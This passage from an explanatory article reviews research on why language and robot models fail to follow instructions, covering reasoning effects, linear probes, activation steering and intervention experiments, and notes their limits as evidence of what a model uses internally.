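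The average effect is small because gains on some constraints offset losses on others. Senthil Kumar defined the two categories partly from Qwen3's results, so some of the contrast for Qwen3 follows from how the categories were chosen. Hunyuan is a better test because the categories were already fixed. All four of its models showed the same contrast.

Longer answers explain much of the loss on precision constraints. Among pairs of Qwen3 answers with similar lengths, the loss was only about two points. That comparison leaves out the cases where reasoning changed the length most, so it isn't a reliable estimate of the loss that length doesn't explain.

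The reasoning text also shows that the models hadn't simply overlooked the constraints. Senthil Kumar used a search-relevance model to score how closely the reasoning related to each constraint. For planning constraints, the score barely correlated with compliance (about 0.02). Average relevance was highest in cases where the model failed with reasoning on but passed with it off. This suggests that a model can write about a constraint at length and then break it. It doesn't show that the discussion causes failure, because harder cases may prompt more of it.

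The large losses reported in 2025 therefore seem to apply mainly to models prompted to reason. Built-in reasoning has a smaller average effect, which can help or hurt. Neither study covers the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the effect on those is uncertain. *Inverse IFEval* found that reasoning mostly helped with instructions that oppose training habits.

### What a linear probe measures

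Language models process text in a series of layers, and each layer represents each token as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A linear probe is a small separate program that tries to read information from these numbers. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w·x + b

Here x is the list of numbers, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. A positive score means "yes" and a negative score means "no". Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples, such as prompts with and without a request for French, and then test the probe on new prompts.

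If a probe can decode an instruction from a model's activity, the information is present in an easily readable form, but the model may not use it. Decoding is therefore another measure of recognition, much like asking the model to repeat the instruction. The instruction is part of the input, so it would be surprising if no layer contained any trace of it.

*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports this kind of gap in robot models. Probes could identify the target named in the current instruction, but the instruction's tokens contributed relatively little to the part of the model that generates movements. The second finding relies on an attention-based measure, so it also isn't a direct test of causation.

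### Predicting compliance before the answer begins

A probe can also be trained to predict whether the model will comply. *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?* (Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues, 2025; first appeared October 2024) tested this on four models that are now old. The tests combined five types of instruction, such as including or avoiding keywords, with the same 100 writing tasks. The probe read the model's activity at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

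A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random compliant response above a random non-compliant one, so guessing would score 0.5. The probes scored between 0.74 and 0.88 on new tasks with familiar types of instruction, but between 0.50 and 0.56 on types that weren't in their training data. Training on all 25 of IFEval's instruction types didn't help much.

Part of the result has a simpler explanation than models "knowing" that they will comply. Some types of instruction are easier to follow than others, so a probe could do fairly well by recognising the type. Phi-3, which had the highest probe score, followed one of the five types every time, so a probe that only detected that type would already predict many successes. Relying on the type would also explain why the probes failed on new types.

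Heo and colleagues tested whether the direction they had found affects behaviour by shifting the models' activity along it. Compliance rose by two to six percentage points, while shifts in random directions lowered it. The direction therefore has some influence, but shifting activity along it prevented only a small share of the failures.

### What would a probe score if it ignored the instruction?

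Probe scores, like compliance scores, can include coincidental successes. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) presents a probe test that removes them. The paper studies world action models, which control robots by predicting future video as well as movements. The probe used the model's representation of each small patch of the camera image to predict whether that patch belonged to the object named in the instruction.

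Most of the image is background, so a probe that always said "no" would be right for 91% of patches. Ji and colleagues therefore scored only patches showing objects that an instruction could name. They averaged two rates: how often the probe accepted patches of the named object, and how often it rejected patches of the other objects. They also used the same image with different instructions. With one red cup and one green cup, the scores in percent would be:

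| What the probe does | Told to pick the red cup | Told to pick the green cup | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts both cups | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always accepts only the red cup | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Accepts the named cup | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Any probe that gives the same answers under both instructions averages exactly 50%, however well it recognises cups. A probe can therefore score above 50% only if its answers change with the instruction.

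The original OpenWAM model averaged 51.5%, barely above that level. Ji and colleagues then trained it on demonstrations that paired the same scene with different instructions and movements, and the score rose to 77.5%. A shorter round of this training raised the success rate on new scenes from 11% to 48%.

Within each version of the model, instructions that were easier to decode tended to succeed more often. But this comparison covered only 36 instructions in 15 scenes, and the correlations (about 0.33) could be due to chance.

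The same experiments cast some doubt on whether total attention explains failures. The shorter training did not detectably change the model's total attention to the words that distinguished the instructions. The attention did become more concentrated in the part of the image showing the named object. Robot models differ from chatbots, so this doesn't refute Li and colleagues' explanation, but it suggests that total attention to a constraint can be a poor measure of its influence.

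### Adding an instruction's internal trace

Researchers can get closer to cause and effect by changing the model's internal activity directly. One way to do this is activation steering:

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in the instruction, such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" with and without a request for JSON.
2. Run both prompts and record the activity at the last token of each, in one layer.
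3. Subtract the activity without the instruction from the activity with it, and average the difference over many pairs.
4. Run a new prompt without the instruction and add the average difference to the activity in the same layer.
5. Check whether the output now does what the instruction would have asked.

If xᵢ⁺ and xᵢ are the activity with and without the instruction for pair i, the average difference over N pairs is

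v = (1/N) × Σ (xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ)

Averaging removes much of what is specific to Messi or any other topic. The software then adds an amount c in the direction of v:

x̃ = x + c × v/‖v‖

For example, suppose the model's activity along this direction averages 5 for instructed prompts and is 2 for the new prompt. The software adds 3 to bring the new prompt up to the average.

*Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues, November 2024) applied this method to instructions about format, length and keywords. In October 2026, Cai and colleagues tested several steering methods on the five constraints in RealControlBench. The table shows compliance in percent. Stolfo and colleagues' figures are for format instructions, and the steered figures for RealControlBench come from the best method for each model.

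| Condition | Stolfo and colleagues, four models | RealControlBench, three models |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | About 10 | 0.5 to 3.2 |
| No instruction, with steering | About 30 | 28.0 to 39.3 |
| Written instruction | 60 to 90 | 89.9 to 95.6 |

Steering raised compliance in both studies, so at least part of the difference in activity affects the output. But steering reproduced less than half of the written instruction's effect. The two studies cover six models, all small, and larger ones may respond differently.

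Both studies also found that steering worked poorly for instructions to end a response with particular words. Stolfo and colleagues had little success with these instructions, and suggest that averaging over prompts with different required sentences had blurred the difference. That can't be the whole explanation, because RealControlBench always used the same closing words, "Hope this helps!", and every steering method still scored 0%. A constant push may make certain words more likely without controlling when the model writes them.

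Other evidence suggests that steering doesn't always reproduce the instruction's meaning. Stolfo and colleagues found that the tokens their difference for Urdu favoured most included "Pakistan" and "Islam", but text with more of these words isn't necessarily in Urdu. A tester therefore has to check whether the response meets the full requirement and also, as Cai and colleagues did, whether it still answers the question.

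### Strengthening a weak instruction signal

Ji and colleagues used a similar subtraction to find out why OpenWAM usually repeated its familiar task. They compared how the model represented two objects in the same scene under two instructions, each naming one of the objects. One part of the difference between the objects, U, stayed the same under both instructions. It includes the objects' appearance and the model's habit of choosing one of them. The other part, I, changed sign when the instruction changed, so the difference is U + I under one instruction and U − I under the other.

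If later computation reads these representations along a direction w, it will choose the named object under both instructions only if

w·I > |w·U|

Wu and Zhang found the same condition in search models, where the shift caused by the instruction has to exceed a document's built-in advantage. A model can therefore represent an instruction correctly and use it in later computation, but still produce its default output because the default is stronger. The output can look the same when later computation doesn't use the instruction. Strengthening the instruction's signal helps to tell these cases apart, because it should have no effect if later computation doesn't use the signal at all.

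In OpenWAM, adding 32 times the instruction signal to the named object's patches raised success from 3.8% to 53.0% on the pick-up tasks in Fang and colleagues' LIBERO-CF. The gripper reached the right object in 80% of attempts, up from 7%. Moving the signal associated with the default from the familiar object to the named one had almost the same effect, with 50.8% success.

These results are good evidence that both signals can control the robot. But the researchers had to know where the named object was to add the signal there, so adding it gave the model information about the object's location. The experiment doesn't show that the model could always have found the right object by itself.

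Ji and colleagues also trained models to make the named object easier to decode. For new instructions, the training supplied the object's location but no demonstrations of the new movements. OpenWAM's success rate across all of LIBERO-CF rose from 5.1% to 65.1%. In one layer, the average instruction signal became about four times as large while its direction stayed nearly the same. This suggests that training mostly strengthened a signal that was already there.

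They then tried this on a real robot that had only pressed a red button in the training recordings. When told to press a green or blue one, the ordinary OpenWAM failed all ten trials, and the version with the extra training succeeded in all ten. In simulation, the extra training lowered success on the original tasks from 94.0% to 89.2%.

### What an intervention leaves open

An intervention is stronger evidence than a probe because the researcher changes the model's activity and observes what happens to its behaviour. A probe only finds a correlation, and the rest of the model may not use the information it reads. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), for example, probes could read the state of the task from agents' activity, but that information didn't explain the agents' poor choices. Changing the agents' reasoning text, even by inserting a single suggested action,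 strongly changed which action they preferred.

Still, a successful intervention shows only that changing a model's activity can alter its behaviour. The model may not rely on the same activity in ordinary runs, especially if the added signal is far stronger than normal, as in Ji and colleagues' experiment. To test whether it does, a researcher could remove the signal from an instructed run and see whether compliance falls. Adding random changes of the same size would show whether any large disturbance has a similar effect.

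Failed interventions are also hard to interpret. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, studied how OLMo-2 models with one billion and seven billion parameters represent instructions such as "state the animal's typical colour" and "state whether it can fly". They copied the activity at the end of the instruction into a run where a filler token had replaced the instruction. The correct answer then ranked higher among the model's likely next tokens, so the copied activity carried some of the instruction's effect.

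Copying the activity from two layers together often helped more than the combined gains from copying each layer separately. A researcher who changes only one layer could therefore find almost no effect even when the instruction matters a great deal. Stolfo and colleagues steered one layer at a time, which may partly explain why steering did so much worse than a written instruction.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues also suggest how a model could represent an instruction without acting on it. Linear probes distinguished the instructions more than 98% of the time, even in base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions. In the one-billion-parameter models, the early layers processed different instructions in nearly the same way, while the later layers used different components for each. The researchers conclude that base models already represent the instruction, and that the later layers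 learn to select the right computation for it during further training. They inferred this from which components were active and didn't test it by switching those components off.

Probes and steering require access to a model's internal activity, so outside researchers can't use them on Claude Code. Researchers could still test some explanations for the missing markers by giving the assistant the marker rule alone, or by changing how much it reasons. These tests would show which conditions make it omit the markers, but not what happens to the rule inside the model.
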